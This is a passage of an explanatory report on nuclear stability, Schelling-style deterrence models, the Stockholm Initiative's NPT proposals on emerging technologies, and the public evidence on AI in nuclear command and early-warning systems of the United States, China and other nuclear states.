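# Emerging Technologies, Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability

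## Nuclear stability and the technologies the Stockholm Initiative named

Nuclear stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed states see no advantage in using their nuclear weapons first, even in a crisis, and no need to build more out of fear of each other. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Strategists have argued since the 1950s about which weapons and procedures make war between such states less likely. In the past decade the argument has widened to new kinds of missile and to non-nuclear technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI), cyberattack and the means of disabling satellites.

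In 2021 the Stockholm Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons, raised these technologies under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under that 1968 treaty, most states forgo nuclear arms, and the first five states in the list above undertake to negotiate disarmament. The Initiative warned that new technologies could create nuclear risks but said little about how, so the mechanisms have to come from deterrence theory.

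### Retaliation and the forces that survive

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it gained. Between nuclear powers, most of that loss would come from retaliation, so deterrence depends largely on whether the victim could still retaliate after the attack, an ability strategists call a second-strike capability. This depends more on whether the weapons would survive than on how many there are. A state with 100 warheads on submarines that nobody can find has a stronger deterrent than a state with 1,000 warheads at a few airfields that one surprise attack could destroy.

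Counterforce is attack on an opponent's nuclear forces, as opposed to its cities or economy. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) framed the defender's problem as how many missiles must survive the opponent's strike for retaliation to be punishing enough. If a state has 400 missiles in silos, and each attacking warhead has an even chance of destroying its target, an attack with 400 warheads, one per silo, leaves about 200 missiles. An attack with 800 warheads, two per silo, leaves about 100. If each warhead's chance of destroying its target rises to 80 per cent, the same 800 warheads leave about 16. Better accuracy can therefore weaken a deterrent as much as a much larger enemy arsenal can. Submarines and mobile launchers are exempt from this calculation only as long as the attacker does not know where they are.

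Crisis stability exists when no side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that waiting will be disastrous. Arms race stability exists when no side feels driven to enlarge or change its forces because of what the other is building. A state can improve one while weakening the other. If it doubles its submarine fleet to protect its second strike, it may be calmer in the next crisis but still alarm a rival into building more. In *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, Heather Williams (2024) connects the two through survivability. She argues that states that rely on nuclear weapons will insist on a force that can survive, so technologies that expose their forces give them a motive to improve those forces. The treaty limits that once restrained such a reaction have weakened. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) note in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that New START, which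 capped Russian and US deployed strategic warheads, has expired.

### From warning to launch

A surviving missile is useless if nobody can order its launch. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. In the American and Russian systems, infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines soon after launch, and ground radars later track the missiles. Duty officers judge whether the data indicate a real attack and report to senior commanders, who advise the president or whoever else has the authority to decide. Any launch order travels over several separate channels, with codes that let the crews of silos, submarines and bombers check that it is genuine. Underground and airborne command posts can take over if an attack destroys the main ones.

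All of this has to happen within the flight time of a missile. An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast may take only 10 to 15, and one fired between neighbours such as India and Pakistan can arrive sooner. Detection and assessment take up the first several minutes, and sending the order and launching the missiles take up several more at the end. That leaves the leader perhaps ten minutes to decide in the 30-minute case and hardly any time in the submarine case. These figures are rough and vary with the route, the target and the state of alert.

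The minutes matter most to a state that plans to launch on warning, which means launching a retaliatory strike once its sensors detect an attack and before the enemy warheads land. Launching on warning can restore the threat of retaliation for a state with vulnerable missiles, because missiles that have left their silos are safe from the incoming attack. However, the state may launch on a false alarm. A state with well-hidden submarines can wait to see whether any warheads explode.

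This trade-off predates the long-range missile. Benjamin Wilson's *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), a history of the idea of stability, describes how American planners in the 1950s tried to protect their bombers by getting them into the air within minutes of an alarm. In 1957 a government panel recommended that the bombers be ready in 7 to 22 minutes, depending on the base, and by October of that year the air force was placing up to a third of them on 15-minute alert. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a defence think tank, recognised that a force that reacts to ambiguous evidence will react to false alarms. He proposed a "fail-safe" procedure in which the bombers would fly to a fixed point and go on to their targets only if they received a further order. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, immediately saw that Soviet officers might mistake the approaching bombers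 for a real attack and strike. Ballistic missiles don't allow even this fail-safe, because they cannot be recalled after launch.

### When striking first looks better than waiting

A small model shows how these pieces bear on the decision to attack. A leader believes that there is a probability p that the other side is about to strike. Suffering that strike would cost Ls. Striking first would cost Lf, the damage from whatever retaliation the opponent could still mount, and the leader pays that cost whether or not the opponent really meant to attack. If neither side attacks, the cost is zero. Waiting then has an expected cost of p × Ls, and striking first has a cost of Lf. Striking first looks better when

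p > Lf / Ls

Suppose Ls is 100. If the opponent's forces are well protected and Lf is 90, the leader must be more than 90 per cent sure of an imminent attack before striking first makes sense. If new sensors and more accurate missiles cut Lf to 40, the threshold drops to 40 per cent. A leader can now have a reason to strike first even when an attack seems less likely than not, although the opponent's intentions have not changed.

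The formula is a special case of one in a footnote to Schelling's chapter on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Schelling compared the loss from attacking by mistake with the loss from failing to attack when the other side was going to attack. Holding back is the better choice as long as the odds of an attack, p/(1 − p), are below the ratio of the first loss to the second. Here the first loss is Lf and the second is the extra loss Ls − Lf, so the condition is p/(1 − p) < Lf/(Ls − Lf), which rearranges to p < Lf/Ls.

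Schelling mainly wanted to know whether two sides' fears of attack reinforce each other. He pictured a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling found that such suspicions need not build on one another when two rational players know the basic risks. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and falling victim to surprise −0.5. He then gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, for example through irrationality or because someone launches the force by mistake. With that chance at 0.2 for each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. With the chance at 0.8, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so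 both attack. War becomes certain once the chance rises above 0.5, while below that level each side's fear of the other's fear adds nothing to the risk.

Schelling found a real spiral once he added an imperfect warning system. Such a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse, and on a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A state that grows more afraid of attack will therefore set its system to react to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its opponent sees the greater danger and does the same. Suppose that each extra point of false-alarm risk on one side leads the other to accept an extra a points, and that the response in the opposite direction is b. An initial disturbance then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ab), which is about 1.3 if a and b are both 0.5 and about 5.3 if both are 0.9. Once ab reaches 1, there is no stable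 equilibrium. Schelling allowed that if the opponent's alertness also makes it harder to surprise, a mistaken attack on it would do the attacker more harm, and the best reply may be to relax.

He also concluded that a state can benefit from its own inability to achieve surprise, an idea that still sounds odd in defence ministries. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. In the threshold model, a state that helps its opponent's forces survive raises its own Lf, and the opponent, who can make the same calculation, has less to fear from it.

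The model gives the leader only two choices, when in practice a leader could also disperse forces, telephone the other capital, launch on warning, or wait a few minutes and look again. It treats p as known to the leader, though no one can measure it, and Schelling's own result depends on both sides seeing the basic risks clearly. It also assumes a leader would accept a sure loss of 40 to avoid an even chance of losing 100. Many leaders would not start a nuclear war on those terms, and if a few surviving warheads can destroy a few cities, Lf may stay intolerably high even after most of the opponent's force is gone. The model also leaves out politics and government. Schelling stressed in the preceding chapter that a decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies are complete and what a subordinate does with delegated authority. The formula is useful for telling which way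 a technology pushes, but not for estimating how likely war is.

Wilson adds a more basic objection. He traces the concept of stability to the economic models that Schelling had worked on in the 1940s, in which a disturbed system returns to balance, whereas strategists have usually treated it as following from the logic of deterrence. Wohlstetter and others then applied the term to basing and targeting plans they already favoured. This history does not make the reasoning wrong, but when an official calls a weapon stabilising or destabilising, the label may serve as an argument for or against buying it.

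### Four routes to instability

The model and the list of things missing from it suggest four routes by which a technology could make nuclear war more likely:

1. It can raise p, by producing false or ambiguous signs of an attack.
2. It can lower Lf, by threatening the opponent's ability to retaliate.
3. It can shorten the time in which people have to decide.
4. It can take the decision away from the people who have the authority to make it.

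Signals can be ambiguous even when nobody has forged them. *Remaining relevant* (Williams, 2020) retells a scenario by the physicist James Acton that involves entanglement, the sharing of sensors, networks or bases by nuclear and conventional forces. During a conventional war, China, Russia or the United States attacks an opponent's satellites to weaken its conventional forces, but those satellites also carry nuclear command traffic. The victim cannot know which function the attacker meant to disable, and it would also expect to lose communications and intelligence just before a nuclear strike. Its estimate of p therefore rises, even though the attacker had no nuclear plans.

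A threat to one state's ability to retaliate affects both sides. If a state becomes able to find and destroy most of its opponent's missiles, its Lf falls. The opponent then has more reason to expect a first strike, so its p rises, and it may put its forces on a quicker trigger. Missile defences can add to the effect by stopping part of a weakened retaliation, and cyberattacks can add to it by blocking the order to retaliate. These capabilities can have this effect even if they do not work as advertised, because a government that believes its deterrent is in danger will act on that belief.

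Time matters because p is an estimate that leaders can improve by checking. Suppose an alarm makes an attack look 50 per cent likely, but ten minutes of checking against a second set of sensors would lower that to 1 per cent. If the threshold is 40 per cent, a leader would hold fire after the check but would have a reason to launch if there were no time for it. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, whose briefing Williams quotes, has warned that machine learning in defence systems could speed up warfare and leave leaders even less time to consider a launch.

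A loss of authority is a different kind of problem, because a president's careful judgement is no protection if the president is not the one deciding. The extreme case would be software that launches without an order, but other cases include an intruder who forges an order and a fault that releases a weapon. In Schelling's terms, all three add to the fixed chance of an attack that no one rationally chose.

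Technology can also strengthen stability through each of these routes. Williams suggests that machine learning could sift intelligence for patterns and anomalies, giving leaders a better picture of an adversary and more time to think. Quieter submarines raise an attacker's Lf. But solving one problem can cause another. Launch on warning protects a state's ability to retaliate but leaves less time to decide. If the state automates part of the process to regain that time, it may weaken human authority over the result.

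### The Stockholm Initiative and its package

Ministers from 16 states without nuclear weapons launched the Stockholm Initiative in June 2019 to reduce polarisation over disarmament and find practical steps towards it, according to the Government Offices of Sweden's *Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament*. PNND, a network of parliamentarians who work for disarmament, noted that some of the founders relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection and others did not. Seven of the 16 did (Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea and Spain). The group now has 14 members, which no longer include Indonesia and New Zealand. Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO, so nine of the 14 now rely on allied nuclear weapons.

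Switzerland drafted most of the Stockholm Initiative's *A Nuclear Risk Reduction Package* (2021), a working paper for the NPT's Tenth Review Conference. Risk reduction here means measures that make nuclear use less likely without necessarily cutting arsenals. The Initiative asked the conference for a declaration, a set of commitments and a follow-up process. The declaration would reaffirm the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons and acknowledge that no one should ever use them again. The most important commitment was to a broader dialogue on risk among the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states (the P5). The follow-up process would continue work on the subject after the conference through a standing agenda item and possibly a United Nations expert group.

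The passages on technology in the Stockholm Initiative's *A nuclear risk reduction package* (2022) match those of the previous year almost word for word, although by the time the conference met in August 2022, Russia had invaded Ukraine and the number of states backing the paper had grown from 20 to 31.

| Paragraph | Content in May 2021 | Change in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lists "potentially destabilizing" technological developments among the reasons for concern | Copy-editing only |
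| 8(d)(ii) | Proposes hotlines, joint data centres and military dialogue against miscalculation, misperception and accidental use | Copy-editing only |
| 8(d)(iii) | Seeks steps to stop cyber, AI, machine learning and new delivery systems from adding to nuclear risk; asks in a separate sentence how technology may lessen risk | Folds the request about benefits into the same sentence |
| 8(d)(iv) | Puts offensive and defensive systems, dual-capable long-range systems and counterspace capabilities on the P5 agenda | No change of substance |
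| 10(b)(iii) | Encourages research on emerging technologies, including offensive cyber capabilities and AI | No change of substance |

A dual-capable system can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Counterspace weapons destroy, jam, blind or hack satellites and their ground stations.

The package thus lists categories of technology with very little about mechanisms. It notes that AI and delivery systems may worsen nuclear risks, but does not specify whether the danger comes from false warnings, submarines becoming easier to find, or leaders having less time to decide. Paragraph 8(d)(ii) mentions miscalculation and misperception but not AI or cyber, and the Initiative did not connect those risks to those technologies. The request to consider how technologies may lessen risks is equally general.

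Some of this vagueness probably came from the need to keep a mixed group together. At a May 2021 webinar on the paper, hosted by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), Williams noted that it did not call for a policy of no first use. She and Reto Wollenmann, the Swiss official who presented the paper, attributed this to an inclusive approach, since neither the members nor the nuclear-weapon states agreed on the question. According to VCDNP's report on the event, *Nuclear Risk Reduction and the Tenth NPT Review Conference* (2021), the British ambassador, Aidan Liddle, preferred a narrower notion of "strategic" risk that excludes the safety and security of the weapons themselves. The Mexican diplomat María Antonieta Socorro Jáquez Huacuja credited the paper with introducing new topics such as emerging technologies, but warned against any talk of risk reduction that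 made nuclear weapons look legitimate. It would have been hard to get all of them to accept a detailed account of which technology endangers whose deterrent.

The 2022 conference did not supply one either. Williams counted 27 uses of the word "technology" in its draft final document, only one of which concerned the effect of emerging technologies on nuclear use or disarmament. That passage would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to "better understand and minimize vulnerabilities", without specifying how, but Russia blocked the document.

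### What the Initiative added in 2025

The Stockholm Initiative came closer to an explanation in its April 2025 working paper, *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control*. Its members wrote that AI, cyber capabilities and space technologies, though not necessarily new, may make nuclear use more likely through accidents, escalation or unauthorised actions, and discussed each field in turn.

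The Stockholm Initiative was concerned that AI could lead to misinterpretation. Errors could come from design flaws, biases in data or algorithms, deliberate misuse, or the way AI applications interact with an ongoing conflict. Its account of cyber risks is the most concrete. An intruder could manipulate, disrupt or disable critical components of NC3, and a falsified warning signal or altered data could wrongly persuade leaders that an attack was imminent. The Initiative also noted that many NC3 systems depend on satellites for early warning, navigation and secure communications. An attack on those satellites could leave a government unsure of what was happening and less able to manage the crisis.

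Most of this concerns the first of the four routes, raising p. The members also addressed authority by insisting that decisions on nuclear use stay with humans. That principle was part of a set of proposed commitments, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that negotiators dropped it from the last draft at the 2026 conference. The other two routes get much less attention. The working paper does not discuss decision time, and it does not list new missiles, which were in the 2021 package, among the risks. It also does not mention that better sensors and data analysis could expose the forces on which retaliation depends.

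That omission is clearest in the half of the paper on benefits. The members expected AI to help detect treaty violations in large volumes of satellite and sensor data, and cyber tools to make monitoring more efficient. They also welcomed satellite imagery precise enough to track nuclear facilities and missile movements, because it could reduce the need for inspectors on the ground. But the same tracking that an inspector can use to check that a state has no more mobile missiles than it declared can also help a military planner find and destroy those missiles, which lowers Lf.

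## How far AI has entered nuclear command systems

Computers have helped to run nuclear command systems since the 1950s, so how far AI has entered them depends partly on what counts as AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons for decades. That is true if AI includes software that follows rules its programmers wrote. There is much less evidence that nuclear command systems use software that learns from data, and no nuclear-armed state has publicly confirmed putting a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, into its own.

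### Rules, learned patterns and language models

In 1958 the US Air Force began operating SAGE, a network of computers that combined reports from many radars into one picture of approaching bombers. Missile warning still works on a similar principle. A simplified rule might raise an alert when an infrared sensor detects a source above a certain brightness that moves for several seconds along a path a rocket could follow. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can read the rule to find out why an alert went off. Mishra and Reiner report that warning systems use such rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) therefore calls the present American systems semi-automated.

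In machine learning, engineers give a program many labelled examples, such as sensor tracks marked "missile" or "not a missile", and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Older methods rely on experts to choose which features of the data matter, such as speed or brightness, while deep learning uses a neural network with many layers of calculation to extract the features itself. Such a network can find patterns that no engineer could have written down, but when it makes a mistake there is no readable rule to inspect, and its accuracy may drop on events unlike its training examples. Mishra and Reiner note that nuclear planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, a preference that counts against deep learning in particular.

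A large language model is a deep-learning program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can summarise intelligence reports, draft options for a commander or, when connected to other software as an "agent", carry out a series of tasks. It may give different answers to the same question. It is also far more general than a warning algorithm, which does one job in one place. A staff officer could use a language model to condense a report that later reaches a nuclear commander, without anyone deciding to automate a nuclear function.

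Officials rarely distinguish between these technologies in their statements, and even specialists confuse them. Mishra and Reiner describe expert systems, which apply stored rules drawn from experts, as deterministic but also as improving with experience, which a fixed set of rules cannot do. An official who announces "AI in NC3" may mean a neural network that classifies missile tracks or a program that predicts when a radio will need repair.

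### What the software does, function by function

For sensing, the public record shows rule-based systems in use and machine learning in development. Agahi describes software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force, which operates the warning satellites. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators can discard false tracks. It is not publicly known whether the Space Force has put the software into service. Agahi also discusses proposals for software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or detect a failing sensor from its odd readings.

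Data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors into one picture, is the best-documented use of newer AI. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack, uses a system called Pathfinder. According to Mishra and Reiner, it draws on more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors whose data had stayed in separate systems. Operators can now assess threats faster. But NORAD watches for bombers and cruise missiles as well as ballistic missiles, so its use of Pathfinder does not show that machine learning shapes what a president would be told about a ballistic missile attack.

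The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, has asked for a more ambitious AI system that would combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified reports on space and missile threats. Its call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, closed on 24 September 2026. The software must make new data available within five seconds of arrival, and preferably within two. It must show its reasoning, sources and level of confidence. It must also provide displays for human operators and send data directly to other machines to drive automated command-and-control processes. DIU did not describe the system as part of NC3, but it would cover missile threats, and the time limits show that DIU wants little delay between detection and use.

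The step after fusion is threat assessment, and Agahi reports that humans still do this in the American system. Mishra and Reiner suggest that predictive software could estimate the risk of escalation from the movements of nuclear forces, and that language-processing software could search diplomatic messages for signs of a change in alert status. They write that the second use is already common, but they cite an academic article on arms control and name no programme. For machine learning in general, they cite research at a US Army laboratory that did not concern nuclear command. These claims are plausible but remain conjecture for NC3.

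Nuclear planners select targets and prepare attack options long before a crisis, and software that revised those options quickly would be useful. The documented work is on conventional planning. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes AI agents for that purpose, but no public source shows such agents being used for nuclear planning.

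There is even less information on communications. Mishra and Reiner say that expert systems improve the flow of information within NC3, but give no example. Saalman's (2026) survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, includes the US Air Force's NC3 terminals and radios among the places where AI may be in use or on its way. She describes its role there as diagnostics, which means checking that equipment works rather than deciding which messages get through.

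In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the American analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) cite AI for NC3 cybersecurity as an example of work that has continued while other nuclear uses have waited. They do not describe the tools. In ordinary networks, such software learns the usual pattern of traffic and flags departures from it, and a nuclear version would presumably work similarly.

Maintenance is probably the easiest use of AI to introduce into nuclear command systems. Mishra and Reiner describe algorithms that use past failures to predict when equipment will break down, so that crews can replace parts in time. A bad prediction usually means a wasted repair or an unexpected outage, although an outage could be serious if it disabled a warning radar during a crisis. Saalman summarises the AI strategy of the US agency that builds and maintains nuclear warheads, but that strategy covers the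 design, manufacture and inspection of the weapons, not the command system.

### American plans and priorities

The United States is replacing most of its nuclear forces at once. The Congressional Research Service (2025) points out that the air force and navy have to keep old missiles, submarines, bombers and NC3 systems running while they develop new ones. It cites an estimate of $946 billion over ten years for all nuclear forces, of which NC3 accounts for only part. The replacement programme matters for AI because learning software is easier to design into a new network than to add to equipment from the 1970s. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) hearing in October 2025, a senator credited General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), with a roadmap for NC3 technology and said that Cotton's successor would need to continue it.

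The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI, promising only new technologies for displaying information and analysing data. In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that STRATCOM would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", while people kept authority over nuclear use. Mishra and Reiner take the contrast as a sign that integration is gaining momentum. But in the same testimony, which both they and Saalman quote, Cotton spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", and said the command needed data scientists to exploit the technology fully. This suggests that adoption was still incomplete, so the testimony is good evidence that STRATCOM wanted AI but weak evidence that it already had it.

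Admiral Richard Correll, who took over in December 2025, has been less specific. He told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that AI, autonomous weapons and quantum technology were changing the character of war, according to The Washington Times (2026). When he opened STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium later that year, he listed modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's tasks, Salem reported in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. That list leaves open how much of the AI he expects to put into NC3.

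Scharre and Depp, outside researchers who study military uses of AI, wrote in June 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was focusing its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. American forces had already used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran.

Three days earlier, the journalist Daniel Boguslaw had argued almost the opposite in *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in The New Republic. Citing contracts, government documents and commanders' statements, he claimed that the AI used against Iran was now coming to the nuclear arsenal. His main concern is "left of launch" operations, which use sabotage, cyberattacks or air strikes to try to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. He contends that the military is increasingly building AI into systems that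 predict a nuclear launch and identify what to attack in order to prevent it.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Scharre and Depp were assessing the Pentagon's priorities for its own nuclear operations, while Boguslaw was writing largely about intelligence and strike systems aimed at another country's. Contracts can show that the Pentagon is paying for such software, but not that a nuclear commander relies on its predictions. Scharre and Depp's judgement is therefore the better guide to NC3 itself, while Boguslaw's argument is more relevant to what NC3 may receive from outside.

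### China's official texts and technical literature

Saalman's survey, published in February 2026, compares official documents with technical, media and industry reports from China, India and the United States. China's government publishes principles more readily than details. Its November 2025 white paper named strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities of its nuclear force, but didn't explain what AI contributes to them. According to the American study Saalman relies on for the chain of command, orders in a nuclear campaign would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional operations. The same study describes a growing network of warning radars and satellites that would send data to joint command posts.

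The technical literature contains more evidence, though little of it is explicitly nuclear. A state aerospace company began work in 2015 on deep learning that would recognise targets by combining data from several radars. China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly developed AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, manoeuvring weapons that are harder to track than ordinary warheads. In 2020 the Chinese military branch then responsible for space and cyber operations ordered an AI platform to detect cyber threats. Researchers from that branch later connected an experimental military AI to two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human opponents. The armed forces also use the DeepSeek model for non-combat support. Saalman does not link any of these projects to a nuclear command post.

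Her summary is firmer than her evidence in places. In it, she states that China has integrated AI-related decision-making functions into the H-6N and H-20 bombers, but in the body of the survey she writes only that these aircraft "may have some level of AI inclusion". The detailed entries for several missiles also describe what AI could improve. The survey is therefore a more reliable guide to where Chinese engineers might apply AI than to what they have installed.

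Chinese scholars disagree about whether using AI in nuclear command systems would be wise. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University said that better AI reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information, but warned that it could also expose mobile missiles and increase the pressure to strike first. A maritime academic argued in 2022 that AI could make warning systems more reliable and reduce misjudgement. Another specialist has warned that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would leave leaders doubting its decisions in an emergency. Much of this literature draws on Western publications, so it may reflect the researchers' reading as much as what China's armed forces are building.

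### Russia and the other nuclear-armed states

Saalman did not cover Russia, and Russian officials publish little about the software in their command system. The best-known example of Russian automation, the Soviet-era Perimeter system for passing on a launch order after an attack on the leadership, predates modern machine learning. Russia has been replacing its Soviet warning satellites and radars, which gives its engineers the same chance to add new software that modernisation gives the Americans. It is not publicly known whether they have done so. The Tsinghua authors wrote that American progress in tracking mobile launchers worries Russia as well as China. That worry would be one motive for Russia to speed up its warning and command systems.

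India has published an outline of its command structure but almost nothing about AI within it. Under a 2003 government statement, only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. A defence ministry task force mentioned nuclear applications of AI in 2018 without specifics, and a 2022 catalogue of the ministry's AI projects does not contain the word "nuclear", as Saalman notes. She finds signs of AI in the manufacture of nuclear-capable missiles and in the management systems of new warships, including nuclear-powered ones. India's policy of no first use reduces the need for very fast decisions, though India still needs a command system that can survive an attack.

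Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and France keeps most of its weapons there, so both have less reason to automate the first few minutes after a warning. Neither government has published an inventory of AI in its nuclear command system. Pakistan has disclosed that a National Command Authority controls its weapons, but not what software supports it. Indian missiles could reach Pakistan within minutes, so faster processing might appeal to Pakistani planners, but that is a guess based on geography. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so its well-documented use of AI to find conventional targets is not firm evidence of how it runs its nuclear command. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic strike, following a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify whether people or machines would start the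 strike.

### Why the evidence is thin

Governments have good reasons to hide these details. An opponent who knew which algorithm separated real missiles from false tracks could try to deceive it, and one who knew which software guarded a network could look for its flaws. Software is also hard to observe from outside. A satellite photograph can reveal a new radar, but it can't show whether the computers behind it run fixed rules or a neural network.

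Most public information about AI in nuclear command systems comes from people who are selling something or defending a budget. Contracts show what an agency ordered, and company announcements describe what the company hopes to deliver. Either may appear years before a working system, or never lead to one. Commanders may exaggerate their use of AI to impress an adversary, or play it down to reassure voters.

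Differences in openness also distort comparisons between states. Saalman found that the United States provides by far the most official material on AI and nuclear weapons, with China a distant second. Indian officials refused to discuss the subject when she interviewed them in 2018, and she reports that online references to nuclear lessons in India's AI diplomacy have since been disappearing. An inventory built from public sources may therefore overstate how advanced the United States is relative to the others. For the most secretive states, a lack of reported uses is almost no evidence of whether they use AI in these systems.

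### How conventional AI reaches nuclear decisions

Even a complete inventory of NC3 would miss some of AI's influence. *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) distinguishes nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from NC3, the hardware and software that make it possible. Advanced AI can affect how that authority is exercised without being part of NC3. Shanahan, a retired air force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects the most consequential risks to come from AI that changes what commanders believe and how fast they act, including AI in the conventional surveillance and decision-support systems around the nuclear enterprise.

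The simplest way for AI to influence nuclear decisions without any new software in NC3 is through intelligence. Suppose a conventional headquarters uses AI to combine satellite images, intercepted messages and reports of troop movements. The software concludes that an adversary is dispersing its mobile missiles, and an analyst puts the conclusion into a briefing. By the time a nuclear commander reads it, the briefing may no longer show that a model produced the judgement, or how confident the model was, but it still raises the commander's estimate of the chance of an attack.

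Several reports can also share a hidden source. Suppose officers put the chance of an imminent attack at 1 per cent, and a certain kind of report is 20 times as likely to appear before a real attack as at other times. One such report should raise their estimate to about 17 per cent, and two independent reports should raise it to about 80 per cent. But if two headquarters have used the same model on the same data, the second report adds nothing, and the estimate should stay at about 17 per cent. Treating the reports as independent would push the estimate past the 40 per cent threshold at which the leader in the earlier example would strike first. Human analysts also make this error, which they call circular reporting. A widely shared AI system could make it more common, because reports from different offices would look independent. DIU requires its software to record the origin of its data,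 but this would help only if the record stayed attached to the conclusion as it moved from one headquarters to another.

AI can also affect nuclear decisions by speeding up conventional war. If AI lets one side choose and strike targets within seconds, the other may lose radars, communications or air bases before its leaders understand what is happening. Where those assets also serve nuclear forces, conventional AI creates the same ambiguity as in Acton's satellite scenario, and the nuclear command has less time to interpret the attack. In a 2024 speech that Saalman quotes, Cotton presented closer integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities as an advantage of American AI. That integration would also make it harder to keep the effects of conventional AI out of nuclear decisions.

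## Early warning and false alarms

Missile warning officers have only minutes to find out whether an alarm is real, so two reports that seem independent but share a source are especially dangerous. Warning systems guard against this by using sensors that work on different physical principles. Software that filters or combines the sensors' data could make alarms more accurate, but it could also introduce the same error into reports from different sensors.

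### From the satellite to the president

The most detailed public timetable of the American sequence comes from a former missile launch officer. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, counted the minutes from the launch of Russian long-range missiles:

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the rocket exhaust and sends the data to NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon |
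| 4 | Duty teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers call the president and whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
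| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves their identity with a code; the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20–27 | Crews check the order and launch the missiles in silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The satellite can detect a missile only while its engines burn, for about four to seven minutes. The radar bounces radio waves off the missile and has to wait until it rises above the horizon. Computers turn both sets of readings into tracks. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the US military's 2011 instruction on missile warning, which has been partially released. The instruction divides the work into three stages. Detection picks out a possible launch from background such as the aurora or solar glare, discrimination establishes whether it threatens American interests, and notification passes the result to the command posts.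 Each report may travel over two communication links, so the processor discards duplicates to keep one launch from looking like two.

In Blair's timetable, officers call the president and begin the briefing on retaliation with satellite data alone, before the radars have detected anything. His schedule allows the president up to seven minutes to weigh the options, whereas Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three minutes at best. If the president waits for radar confirmation at minute 15, Blair's schedule leaves two minutes before the order has to go out, which is close to Lewis's estimate.

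An attack from a nearby submarine would leave even less time. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* recounts how William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone that a warning system had detected a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The alarm was false, but it made Odom wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

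### Why two kinds of sensor have to agree

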